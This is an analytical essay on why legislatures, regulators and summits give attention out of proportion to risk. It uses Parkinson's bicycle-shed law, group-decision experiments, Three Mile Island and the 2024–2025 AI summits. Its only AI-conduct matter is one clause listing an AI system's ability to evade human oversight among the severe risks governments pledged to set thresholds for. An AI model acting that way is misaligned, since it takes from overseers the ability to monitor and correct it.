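# Why technology governance attends to minor issues while larger risks wait

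## The claim and its terms

Technology governance is the work of the legislatures, regulators, expert committees and international meetings that set rules for new technologies. Critics have long complained that these bodies spend much of their effort on small, familiar or easily settled matters and put off dealing with larger dangers. They have said this about public budgets, nuclear reactors and pandemic planning, and now say it about artificial intelligence (AI).

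American nuclear regulation in the 1970s is a well-documented case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, concentrated on one dramatic kind of accident, the break of a huge pipe that carries cooling water. It paid little attention to small leaks, although WASH-1400, a government study of 1974, had shown that they were much more likely than large breaks and could lead to the same consequences. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then failed to close. A control-room light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from WASH-1400's probabilities that the industry should have expected such an accident within the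 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run.

AI diplomacy offers a more recent contrast. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks" from the most capable AI systems, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, or an ability to evade human oversight. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they hoped to have proposals to discuss before the next summit, in France. Nine months later the Council of the European Union circulated the text for that summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It announced an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. It contained no thresholds for severe risk, and its paragraph on safety praised the earlier summits and promised more work on information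 integrity and transparency. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The general claim is that institutions regularly give technology risks attention out of proportion to the harm those risks could do, and that people suffer harm that better-aimed attention would have prevented. Nobody can test this hypothesis until its terms are defined more precisely.

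### Agenda, attention, consequence

An institution's *agenda* is the set of issues it is actively working on at a given time. In *The Politics of Attention*, the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner (2005) use "agenda setting" to mean the process by which a government sorts incoming information for action and gives attention to some problems rather than others.

*Attention* is the time, staff, money or text that an institution gives to an issue. An institution can give an issue much of one and little of another, so a study has to state which it counts. A board that stops meeting withdraws time. The Commission on Three Mile Island looked at staff when its chapter on the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* described the branch that monitored operator training as weak and understaffed. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026)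 count text. They recorded the share of 684 US federal documents on AI that mentioned each risk and, of those, the share that treated it in any detail. Text is the easiest of the four to count, but it is a rough measure of effort. Their tally, for example, gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive action and includes proposals as well as enacted law.

*Consequence* means expected harm, which is probability times severity, summed over a risk's possible outcomes, including severe but unlikely ones. In an invented example, a large pipe break has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, a small leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and either would do $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year from the large break and $1 million a year from the leak. An engineer who looks only for the most frightening accident will still study the large break first, even though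 the leak has ten times the expected loss.

A *peripheral issue* is one whose share of attention is large relative to its consequence. Even a serious issue can be peripheral by this definition, as the large pipe break was by the figures in WASH-1400. A trivial matter that takes up only five minutes a year is not peripheral.

The word also means nothing without a ranking of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Overreliance on AI systems ranked 8th of 24 risks when the experts picked the three that most concerned them, and 20th when they estimated severity. A government that gave overreliance a middling share of its time would be giving it too much time by the severity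 ranking and possibly too little by the ranking of concern.

Critics of the AI summits have judged the summit texts by different priorities. In *Leaked* (2025), the newsletter Transformer quoted Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, who objected that the draft for Paris left out the dangers of superintelligent AI altogether. A year later, after the summit in New Delhi, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed the declaration there as "generic voluntary promises". She complained, as Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, that it suited the industry and did not meaningfully protect the public. A text that satisfied Miotti could still leave Kak unhappy. Calling an issue minor without explaining how the issues are ranked therefore assumes that everyone shares the same ranking.

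### The argument in four premises

The case for moving attention from one set of risks to another rests on four premises:

1. Institutions have limited attention, so that more for one issue means less for others.
2. Risks differ greatly in consequence.
3. Institutions allot attention by features other than consequence, such as drama, familiarity or ease.
4. More attention to the risks that now get little would reduce harm.

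The scarcity of attention is the least controversial of these premises. Jones and Baumgartner observe that governments seldom lack information; agencies, researchers and lobbyists give officials more than they can sort. British pandemic planning is an example. From 2018 the government asked civil servants to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, under the codename Operation Yellowhammer. The BBC's Jim Reed, in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, described documents showing that the Department of Health had slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 strands of pandemic work as a result. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, a cross-Whitehall group, did not meet in the year to November 2019. Planning for a no-deal exit was also important, so the case shows one serious issue crowding out another. The premise would be false if institutions routinely took on new issues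 by adding people and meetings, with no loss elsewhere. A rise in attention to one topic therefore does little by itself to support the premise. A researcher also has to find a topic that lost attention and some sign that the two changes are connected.

It is less obvious that risks differ greatly in consequence. If expected harms were similar, almost any division of effort would do about as well as any other, and there would be little to complain about. The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some support to this doubt. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, experts gave the five highest risks mean severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards instead, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 5% for each of the 24 risks and at about 12% for the highest, a modest spread of less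 than two and a half to one. But the scale itself may have made the risks look more alike than the experts believed. "Catastrophic" began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and had no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a million people got the same rating as one that killed everybody. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, where, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, they may be especially worried. The close scores therefore don't settle whether the risks differ greatly in consequence.

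The third premise concerns how institutions choose which risks to address. The Commission's *Attitudes and Practices*, from the investigation of Three Mile Island, traces the NRC's emphasis to asking what the worst possible equipment failure was, a question that regulators and industry found natural. They studied the huge pipe break diligently and came to believe that if they could control it, they need not worry about lesser accidents. They were guided by how dramatic an accident would be instead of by its expected harm. The NRC's own history records a greater focus on severe accidents and human factors after the accident. WASH-1400 had set out the likelihood of small leaks five years earlier, but the agency changed course only after everyone had seen one.

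One case cannot establish a general premise. The evidence would count against the premise if attention rose and fell with estimated harm, and if neither drama nor familiarity helped predict attention once harm was held constant. A mismatch between attention and harm would not be enough to confirm the premise, since officials who allotted their time at random would also produce one.

The remaining premise is that more attention would help. At Three Mile Island it almost certainly would have. In September 1977 the same type of valve that later failed there had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. The plant was running at only 9% power, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that at full power the same sequence could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official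 pointed out the danger of operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also analysed the problem. Nobody passed clear instructions on to the utilities, although a letter to plant operators would have cost very little compared with the billion-dollar accident that followed. When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage had they left it alone.

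Few neglected risks have a fix like that. The premise fails wherever nobody knows how to reduce the risk, or wherever extra attention produces more writing without changing anyone's conduct. It can also fail because some risks look small *because* institutions watch them closely, and would grow if the watching stopped. If a regulator neglected large pipe breaks to focus on small leaks, for example, large breaks might become more common. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how tractable each risk was, meaning how much of the problem one more unit of effort would solve. The experts did expect practical safeguards to lower the severity of all 24 risks, with the largest falls among the most dangerous ones, but the researchers note that a risk that starts high also has more room to fall. A list of the gravest risks therefore doesn't show where another official would help most.

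### Mismatch, cause and mistake

People who make this complaint often treat three claims as one: that the attention governance gives to issues doesn't match their consequences, that a particular cause produced the mismatch, and that the mismatch is a mistake. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

In the study by Hung and colleagues, finance had the widest divergence of any sector between how vulnerable experts rated it and how often federal AI documents mentioned it. The Delphi experts gave the finance and insurance sector the highest possible median rating for vulnerability on 17 of the 24 risks. One of these was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, yet only 20% of the documents that discussed this risk also mentioned finance. Public administration, which the experts thought less vulnerable on most risks, appeared in more than half of the documents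 in every broad category of risk. Hung and colleagues warn that the comparison can only rank sectors, not measure the size of a gap, because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity.

This mismatch does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The documents came from a collection that leaves out most laws of general application, and general law regulates finance heavily. A swindler who clones a customer's voice to empty a bank account commits fraud under statutes that never mention AI. A legislature that writes no new AI rule for that offence has neglected nothing, and may have saved time for risks that no existing law covers. Hung and colleagues add that AI may create problems in finance that the general rules miss, such as decisions that no one can explain, so this defence applies only where general law already covers the problem.

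The causes also need separate evidence. Transformer took the thin Paris draft as a sign of a "dangerous disconnect" between policymakers and what experts predict. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numerique, gave Euronews (2025) a more mundane explanation for the declaration's weakness. She said that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end in platitudes. If the problem is a disconnect, better briefings for ministers might help. If it is the number of countries drafting, briefings would not solve it, and the remedy is a smaller group of signatories or a different forum.

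Ignorance may also be the wrong explanation, though it sounds plausible. In his *Supplemental View*, Thomas Pigford, who co-wrote the Commission's report, reminded its readers that specialists had known about small-break accidents, analysed them and predicted them before 1979. The NRC had access to this knowledge but did not use it systematically in its licensing reviews.

Four causes recur in writing on the subject, and they predict different patterns. If the cause is committee triviality, as in C. Northcote Parkinson's story of a finance committee, members will spend the most time in a single meeting on cheap, simple items and quickly approve expensive, difficult ones. If it is limited attention, an institution should barely respond to a growing problem for years, then overreact once some event exposes it. Nondecisions, the use of power or procedure to keep an issue from being raised at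 all, predict silence on matters that threaten whoever controls the agenda, even where the people affected know about the harm and want to raise it. If researchers choose tractable questions, their work will cluster where data and methods are readily available, and will shift when a new method arrives, whether or not the risk has changed.

A single case can fit more than one of these. The NRC's turn after 1979 looks like limited attention. But the Commission also found that the outside committee advising the agency on reactor safety had part-time members and a very small staff. The members tended to concentrate on their own areas of expertise, which left the review of each licence fragmented. This resembles what Parkinson described, except that the members' specialities were not trivial.

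## The law of triviality in committees

C. Northcote Parkinson, a British naval historian, set out the law of triviality in *Parkinson's Law* (1957), a book of comic essays on administration. He imagined a finance committee considering three items and claimed that it would spend time on each in inverse proportion to the sum involved.

| Item | Cost | Time | Cost per minute of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
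| Atomic reactor | $10,000,000 | 2½ minutes | $4,000,000 |
| Bicycle shed for the clerical staff | $2,350 | 45 minutes | $52 |
| Coffee for a welfare committee | $57 a year | 75 minutes | $0.76 |

Of the committee's eleven members, four, including the chairman, don't know what a reactor is, and three more don't know what it is for. Only two of the other four have any idea what one should cost. Mr Isaacson grumbles that he would have preferred other contractors, and the chairman replies that it is too late to pay for the advice again. Mr Brickworth has better objections. He wonders why the estimate is exactly $10 million and why it sets aside so much for contingencies. But his colleagues can't read the blueprint. He would have to start by explaining what a reactor is, and nobody would admit to needing the explanation, so he says he has no comment and the chairman signs the contract.

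Some members now feel uneasy about having contributed so little and want to show that they are paying attention. Anyone can picture a bicycle shed, so they debate it readily. One man thinks asbestos would make a cheaper roof than aluminium, another wants galvanised iron, and a third doubts that the staff deserve a shed at all. Their debate may save $300. The debate about coffee lasts even longer because every member knows about coffee, and it ends with a request for more information at the next meeting.

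Taken literally, the law doesn't fit Parkinson's own numbers. Inverse proportion means that time multiplied by cost is always the same. If the reactor takes two and a half minutes, the shed should take about 177 hours and the coffee ten months of continuous discussion. His numbers show only that cheaper items take longer, and he thought even this pattern reverses for tiny sums. He suggested that a committee would approve $20 as fast as $10 million because it would consider the amount too small to discuss. The longest debates are therefore about sums that are small but still large enough to argue over.

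More importantly, the law is about money, while Parkinson's explanation is about understanding. A $10 million car park is expensive but easy to picture, while a $2,000 change to a reactor's control software is cheap but very hard to follow. If cost determines how long a committee debates an item, it should approve the car park quickly. If understanding does, it will spend all afternoon on the car park and approve the software change without reading it. The story of Mr Brickworth suggests that understanding determines the length of the debate. That possibility is also the more worrying one for technology governance, because a cheap technical change can have severe consequences.

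### From satire to software

Parkinson invented the finance committee and offered no data for the law of triviality. His better-known law, that work expands to fill the time available, did come with figures. The Spectator (1958) quoted his table from the Navy Estimates, in which Admiralty officials increased by 78.45% between 1914 and 1928 while capital ships in commission decreased by 67.74%.

Programmers know the story mainly from a message to the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system. In *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, Poul-Henning Kamp (1999) complained about an argument that had lasted perhaps two weeks. Someone had proposed that "sleep", a command that makes a computer wait for a given number of seconds, should accept fractions of a second. Kamp thought the proposal was well worked out and fully compatible with existing code, yet it had attracted more attention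 than some of the project's real problems. The proposer persisted, and the change went in.

Kamp retold Parkinson's story but attributed the directors' silence about the power plant to trust rather than embarrassment. They cannot grasp the plant, so they assume that somebody else has checked the details, which is reasonable if somebody did. Kamp attributed the fuss over small things to pride, the wish to point at something and claim a part in it, which Danes call "setting your fingerprint".

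Poul-Henning Kamp also noticed that a message to a large group takes far more of its readers' time than its sender's. He wanted mail programs to warn senders that several hundred thousand people would each spend at least ten seconds on the message. For 200,000 readers, that comes to more than 550 hours, while the sender spends a few minutes. Similarly, a committee member who speaks for five minutes to ten colleagues uses 50 minutes of other people's time.

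The term "bikeshed" spread quickly. *How many bikesheds can you build on a pin head?* (Kamp, 2003) scolds the participants in "the most recent couple of bikesheds" without explaining the word. Two years later, *An interesting observation from the FreeBSD FAQ* (Faylor, 2005) passed the project's entry on the subject from one programmers' mailing list to another and called it "spot on". This popularity is weak evidence that the law is true, because people remember long arguments over trivial matters and forget the many trivial changes that nobody discussed.

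### What groups talk about

A proper test would measure how long real committees spend on each item and compare that time with the money or harm at stake. A search for such a study found only popular retellings of the story, though such a study may exist. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on "hidden profile" tasks, in which group members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that they hold separately.

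Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked American students to choose a student president in groups of four. Each of the three candidates had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good ones and four bad ones, and his rivals had four of each; the rest were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the attributes. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad attributes but only two of his eight good ones, and each read a different two. Together, the four members still had all the information and needed only to share it.

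Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, the better candidate, compared with 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything. In one version, where the descriptions favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards, so talking made the error worse. After the discussion, members also remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known at the start. However, Stasser and Titus did not time or record the conversations. They inferred what people had discussed from what people remembered and chose.

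Stasser and Titus argue that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it, because more people could mention it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time. If everyone in a group of four knows it, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, and if everyone in a committee of eleven knows it, the chance is 98%. On this account, Mr Brickworth's doubts would probably go unheard even among colleagues who were happy to admit their ignorance.

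Later work confirms that groups do badly on these tasks. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 experiments in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. Larger groups typically talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone knew. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups picked the inferior option even though members were given the same preferences and paid for good choices, so carelessness alone does not explain the poor decisions.

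The preference for familiar facts is less extreme than the bicycle shed example suggests, though. A separate meta-analysis of 45 effects from 20 publications found that groups did discuss shared facts more, but by a smaller margin than expected. The margin was even smaller when groups had few options or less than half an hour to talk.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, conclude that groups fail because they exchange too little information overall, rather than because they favour what everyone knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found a correlation of 0.56 between how much groups pooled the information that members held separately and the quality of their decisions, which corresponds to about 31% of the variation in quality. If this is right, the chairman has to get Mr Brickworth to speak about the reactor, and cutting the shed debate to five minutes will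 not help by itself. Even getting him to speak may not be enough, because people judge new facts in light of their initial preferences. Faulmüller and colleagues estimated in 2010 that almost half of groups would still fail if their members exchanged everything relevant.

These experiments support only one part of Parkinson's story, that knowledge that few members have tends to stay out of the discussion. Each group had only one decision to make, so the experiments don't test how a group divides its time among several. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021) used experienced participants, 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, but it has the same limitation because they worked on a hidden profile task set by the researchers rather than on their own agendas.

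### Spending too long on close choices

People can also waste time on small decisions when they are alone and well informed. Fredkin's paradox, described by the physicist Edward Fredkin, is that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less.

Suppose an official has to choose between two suppliers. One contract is worth $100,000 to her agency and the other $99,000, but she doesn't know which is which. If she tosses a coin, she loses $500 on average compared with choosing correctly. If her time costs $60 an hour, more than about eight hours of study would cost more than the $500 it could save on average, even if it were certain to reveal the better supplier. Three full working days would cost $1,440. If the contracts were worth $100,000 and $40,000, a mistake would cost $60,000, but she might see the answer in ten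 minutes.

Working out how long to deliberate also takes deliberation. The official should stop when the effort of more thought outweighs any possible gain, but she can only do this if she already knows that the gap is small. The size of the gap is part of what she is trying to find out.

Thinking longer about a close choice can be sensible. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) assumed that people start with rough estimates of each option's value and improve them by thinking. Someone who used time perfectly would then decide quickly when one option was clearly better and more slowly when the two were close. The researchers gave people 27 choices between sums of money at different dates, with real incentives, and their model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that people made more errors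 when their time had more valuable uses, as their rational model predicts if people deliberately accept worse decisions to save time.

In experiments published in 2016, participants spent too little time on problems where the reward for finding the best option was large, and too much on problems where the options were nearly equal in value. When the experimenters cut off decisions that took too long, participants allocated their time better. The cut-off could not have helped if they had already been using their time as well as they could. So close choices may deserve some extra time, but people give them too much.

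The argument over roofing materials fits Fredkin's paradox. Asbestos, aluminium and iron would all keep the rain off, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But the paradox doesn't depend on ignorance or pride, and it applies to expensive items too. A committee could spend months choosing between two almost equally good reactor designs when a deadline or a coin toss would do. If the problem is instead that most members don't understand reactors, a deadline will only give them less time to consider Mr Brickworth's objections.

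### Quick approvals and long quarrels

A short debate doesn't prove neglect. Parkinson's committee discussed the reactor for only two and a half minutes, but it had a subcommittee's report, a design that a professor had approved, and advice from a consulting engineer and a geophysicist. If those people had worked on the reactor for 200 hours, the institution would have given it far more attention than the shed. A researcher who counts only minutes in the main meeting will miss that work and wrongly conclude that committees that delegate well are neglecting major issues.

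Whether the delegation was sound depends on what the earlier reviewers did and on whether an objection could still have stopped the contract. Parkinson's committee does badly on both. Mr Brickworth had noticed things in the estimate that deserved an answer, and the chairman had already dismissed Mr Isaacson's complaint, saying the committee had spent too much to reconsider. Real reviews can fail in the same way when they are fragmented, as the licence reviews were before Three Mile Island, because everyone can honestly believe that someone else has checked.

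A long debate about a small item can also be reasonable if the item stands for something larger. The member who opposes the bicycle shed complains that the committee already does too much for its staff, who will want garages next. He is arguing about what the employer owes its employees and the precedent the shed would set. One way to tell this objection from a dispute about cost is to imagine that a donor offers to pay for the most expensive roof. The members arguing over asbestos and iron to save money would have nothing left to dispute, but the opponent of staff benefits would still object.

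Something similar may have happened at FreeBSD. Kamp wondered why people who had never bothered to improve the command were so agitated when someone much more junior did, which suggests they were quarrelling about rank as much as about fractions of a second. A programmer he had singled out in his message later objected that dismissing ideas as "bikeshedding" could damage a project as badly as accepting too many suggestions. Senior people can use the label to end an argument without answering it. But anyone who wants to prolong a petty dispute can claim that a principle is at stake. That claim is credible only if the parties can name the later decisions that the precedent would affect.

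### Why a legislature is different

The law of triviality plausibly explains how a committee divides its time within a single meeting. Members talk about what they understand, experts often don't share what they know, and choices between nearly equal options take a long time. This explanation assumes that the items are already on the agenda and that the members broadly want the same thing.

A legislature meets neither condition. It works through many committees at once, with staff and specialists, so the length of a debate in the full chamber is an even poorer guide to total effort than it was for the reactor. It also has to choose a few issues from a vast number before any debate begins, and its limited attention matters mainly at that stage. Parkinson's committee didn't have to make that choice, because the reactor was already on its agenda as Item Nine.

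Legislators also have opponents, and conflict changes how well groups pool what they know. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the usual assumption that group members cooperate. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compares discussion groups with information markets, in which people trade on their beliefs about the right answer. Groups did better when nobody had a conflict of interest, and markets did better when some people did. A legislator who says nothing about a flaw in a bill may understand the flaw and hope it stays in. One who talks for an hour about a minor clause may be appealing to voters at home, or using up time so that the next bill fails.

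Parkinson explained parliaments differently. In the chapter before the one on the finance committee, he claims that the outcome in most assemblies depends on an undecided centre, full of people who have not read the papers or cannot follow the debate, and that organisers win them over by arranging who sits next to whom. He exempts the House of Commons, which he says never allows such a bloc to form. This chapter is also a joke, but it is about how one side gets its way, and a legislature can neglect a serious risk because one side prevails, even when every member understands the risk.

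## Limited attention and delayed overreaction

A legislature takes up few issues at a time because its members, like everyone else, can concentrate on only a few. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge, argued that where information is plentiful, the hard part is judging what matters. Jones and Baumgartner build on this idea. An official who lacks facts about a problem can commission a study, but one who already has 500 studies on 50 problems has to set most of them aside, including some that contain accurate warnings.

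Dividing the work among committees and agencies helps up to a point, and most issues stay with them for years. But a major policy change usually needs the attention of party leaders or the whole chamber, and adding a committee doesn't give them more time. The European Parliament, for example, limits the speaking time for each issue in its full sessions, and party leaders divide their share among their members (Greene and Cross, 2016, *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament*).

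Limited time explains why most issues wait, but not which ones get through.

### Which issues get through

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) claimed that Americans' sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. Gupta (2015) notes that he was writing soon after the first Earth Day, when concern about the environment was growing. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists for some time before the public notices it. People then become alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it. Their interest gradually declines once they realise what they would have to give up to make progress. In the final stage, the problem gets little attention, though usually more than it had before its discovery.

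Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looks for the cycle in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. It treats each creation, replacement or abolition of an agency or office as a sign of political attention. The measure is rough, because an agency can change its policies without changing its structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it changed its approach to the environment. Still, almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental organisation fell between 1970 and mid-1982.

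After the excitement faded, governments usually reworked their new agencies rather than abolishing them. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood report that in five policy areas activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Dividing their counts by the number of years in each period gives a less consistent result. Defence rose from about 2 changes a year before its peak to 4.5 afterwards, and welfare from 1 to 2, but transportation fell from 2.2 to 1.8. A burst of alarm can therefore lead to lasting attention, but it doesn't always.

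An issue can also lose attention to competing issues, even if nobody is bored with it. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. According to a summary by Geels and Penna, quoted on the web page *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them alive, and most stay at the margins.

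If Downs is right, interest in a problem should fade even in a quiet year, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk's account implies that it should fall mainly when a rival problem arrives, as happened to pandemic planning in Britain when civil servants had to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Hilgartner and Bosk's emphasis on drama helps explain why sudden, visible events, known as focusing events, move an issue up the agenda. Scientists' warnings about global warming got little public notice until the severe heat and drought of the American summer of 1988. That summer made the warnings easy to picture, though one hot summer is poor evidence about the long-term climate.

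In an interview-based study published in 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. An issue gets decided when someone joins all three during a brief "window". A serious problem can therefore wait for years because nobody has a workable proposal or the government is hostile, while a minor one with a bill already drafted gets through.

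Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Discussing a surge in federal spending on crime, Jones and Baumgartner accept that campaigners probably exploited a window, but ask how anyone would know when to use this explanation and when to credit a general rise in faith in government. Kingdon also gave the media only a small part, because the people he interviewed said that politicians already had more information than they could use. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, reply that the media can matter for this reason, since coverage helps determine which reports politicians notice when they have too many to read.

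### From many signals to one large change

Jones and Baumgartner combine limited attention, competing interpretations and political obstacles in one model. It starts with signals, which are detectable changes in the world, such as a rise in reported burglaries. A signal may be uncertain, because there may be more burglaries or victims may just be reporting more of them. It may also be ambiguous, because a real rise could point to poverty or to poor policing.

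Officials combine many such signals into an impression of how serious a problem is. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to constructing an index, in which each indicator has a weight. Suppose officials judge nuclear power by its cost, its accident record and its waste, but give waste a weight of zero. If the waste problem worsens from 2 to 9 on a ten-point scale, their index doesn't change. If a campaign then persuades them to give waste a weight of 0.5, the index immediately rises by 4.5 points, although nothing has changed at the reactors. Something similar happened in the United States. In the 1950s, Americans saw nuclear power mainly as progress, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental danger, workplace safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jones and Baumgartner think that both new facts and opponents' arguments contributed to this change.

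Governments may not act even when an index is alarming. How alarming it must be depends partly on what else is happening, who campaigns and which party governs. In a busy month, a government can fail to respond to a signal it would otherwise act on. Governments can also overreact to ambiguous signals. Jones and Baumgartner's example is the American attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction.

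Formal procedure then adds institutional friction. A bill in the United States has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president, and opponents can try to stop it at each step. They may not bother to oppose a tiny change. When the signal is very strong, some may give up or even join the winning side and push for more than the signal warrants. Friction therefore holds back the response to weak signals and can amplify the response to strong ones.

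In the simplest version, the response R is proportional to the signal S, so R = βS, where β is a constant. A fixed cost of acting would only subtract the same amount each time. To represent friction that turns into amplification, Jones and Baumgartner use R = βS³. With β set at 1, the three versions compare as follows:

| Signal | Proportional response | Response with a fixed cost of 1 | Cubed response |
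|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 27 |

When the signal doubles from 1 to 2, the cubed response grows eightfold. Cubing many signals produces mostly tiny responses and a few very large ones. Statisticians call such a distribution "fat-tailed" because extreme values are more common than in a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread.

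Jones and Baumgartner measure this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Taking fourth powers gives extreme values more weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. They drew 10,000 random signals from a normal distribution and cubed them to represent the limits of human attention, which raised the kurtosis to 36. Cubing them again to represent friction raised it to 977. When they started with signals spread evenly across a range, with no extreme values, two rounds of cubing still gave a kurtosis of 9.7.

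The researchers acknowledge that the choice of a cube is arbitrary, but the general pattern of delay followed by a strong response is not. They also used a square root to model people who react strongly at first and then calm down. Before they added friction, this version produced a kurtosis below 3, the value for a normal distribution. The model could therefore have been proved wrong if real government budgets had shown no fat tails.

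Most annual changes in American spending commitments since the Second World War were small, but a few were huge, so the distribution of changes has fat tails. Older theories of budgeting held that officials adjust last year's figure slightly. These theories described the small changes well but didn't explain the large ones.

### Measuring what comes in

A fat-tailed budget doesn't by itself prove that officials handle information badly. Problems such as wars and epidemics are rare and sometimes enormous, and if problems have fat tails, a government that responds in exact proportion will have a fat-tailed budget too.

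Jones and Baumgartner's answer relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. If officials combine enough separate indicators, the information they receive should be roughly normal even when some indicators are not, so only their handling of it could produce fat tails. This argument is weaker when one indicator dominates or many move together, as in a financial crisis, when unemployment, bankruptcies and bank losses can all rise at once.

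Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, point out that researchers had mostly inferred disproportionate responses from what governments did, without measuring the information governments received. They compared one kind of information, front-page coverage in The New York Times from 1996 to 2006, with hearings in the US Congress. Normally, more coverage led to more hearings at a steady rate. During "media storms", when coverage of a topic suddenly surged, each extra story led to a larger increase in hearings.

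Two explanations have been proposed for this delayed overreaction. The first is that a congressional committee either holds a hearing or doesn't, so a small increase in coverage often changes nothing. The second is that once a topic draws wide attention, politicians watch one another and rush to be among the first to take it up, and the rush continues partly because others have joined it.

This is good evidence that attention responds unevenly to coverage. It is harder to tell whether Congress overreacted to the problems, since Walgrave and colleagues did not control for how serious the problems were. A media storm may follow an event that deserves many more hearings. More attention also doesn't necessarily mean faster action. In a separate analysis, which Wolfe and colleagues summarise, Wolfe found that heavy media coverage lengthened the time bills took to become law, though it had no direct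 effect on whether they passed.

### Spending and real conditions

A better test of disproportion compares attention with the problem itself. Jones and Baumgartner's clearest example is crime in the United States, which by their figures rose during the 1970s while federal spending on it stayed level. Spending then grew rapidly from 1983 until the end of the Clinton presidency, although crime was falling and surveys showed less drug use. Wolfe and colleagues describe a loop behind the surge, in which rising crime brought news coverage and public concern, which led to new policies and then to more coverage. In their account, the loop continued after crime had stopped rising.

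Comparing the two trends can mislead, though. Crime can fall and still be high enough to justify more spending, and the spending may have caused some of the fall. A fair comparison would estimate how much harm each additional dollar prevented. The timing in the 1970s is harder to defend, because the government did not increase its effort while the problem was growing.

Defence spending shows a similar pattern. The military build-up under President Reagan was larger in real terms than the increases during the Korean and Vietnam wars. Jones and Baumgartner find no evidence that the Soviet threat had grown at the time and conclude that politics drove the increase. They nevertheless call it both good policy and good politics, while noting that it carried a substantial risk of provoking an attack.

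Some large responses also last much longer than others. Spending on science and space rose sharply after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, fell after the moon landings, and then settled at a high level. Energy spending jumped after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and later dropped to a fraction of its peak. Someone who measured attention in a single year could therefore reach very different conclusions about American energy policy depending on the year.

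Governments do respond to real events. Greene and Cross analysed 210,247 English-language speeches in the European Parliament from 1999 to 2014, using software that groups speeches by the words they share. The agenda shifted with treaty referendums and the euro crisis. References to Copenhagen became prominent in climate speeches when the city hosted the 2009 UN summit. The speeches show that members noticed these events, but a count of speeches can't establish whether their attention was proportionate to the harm.

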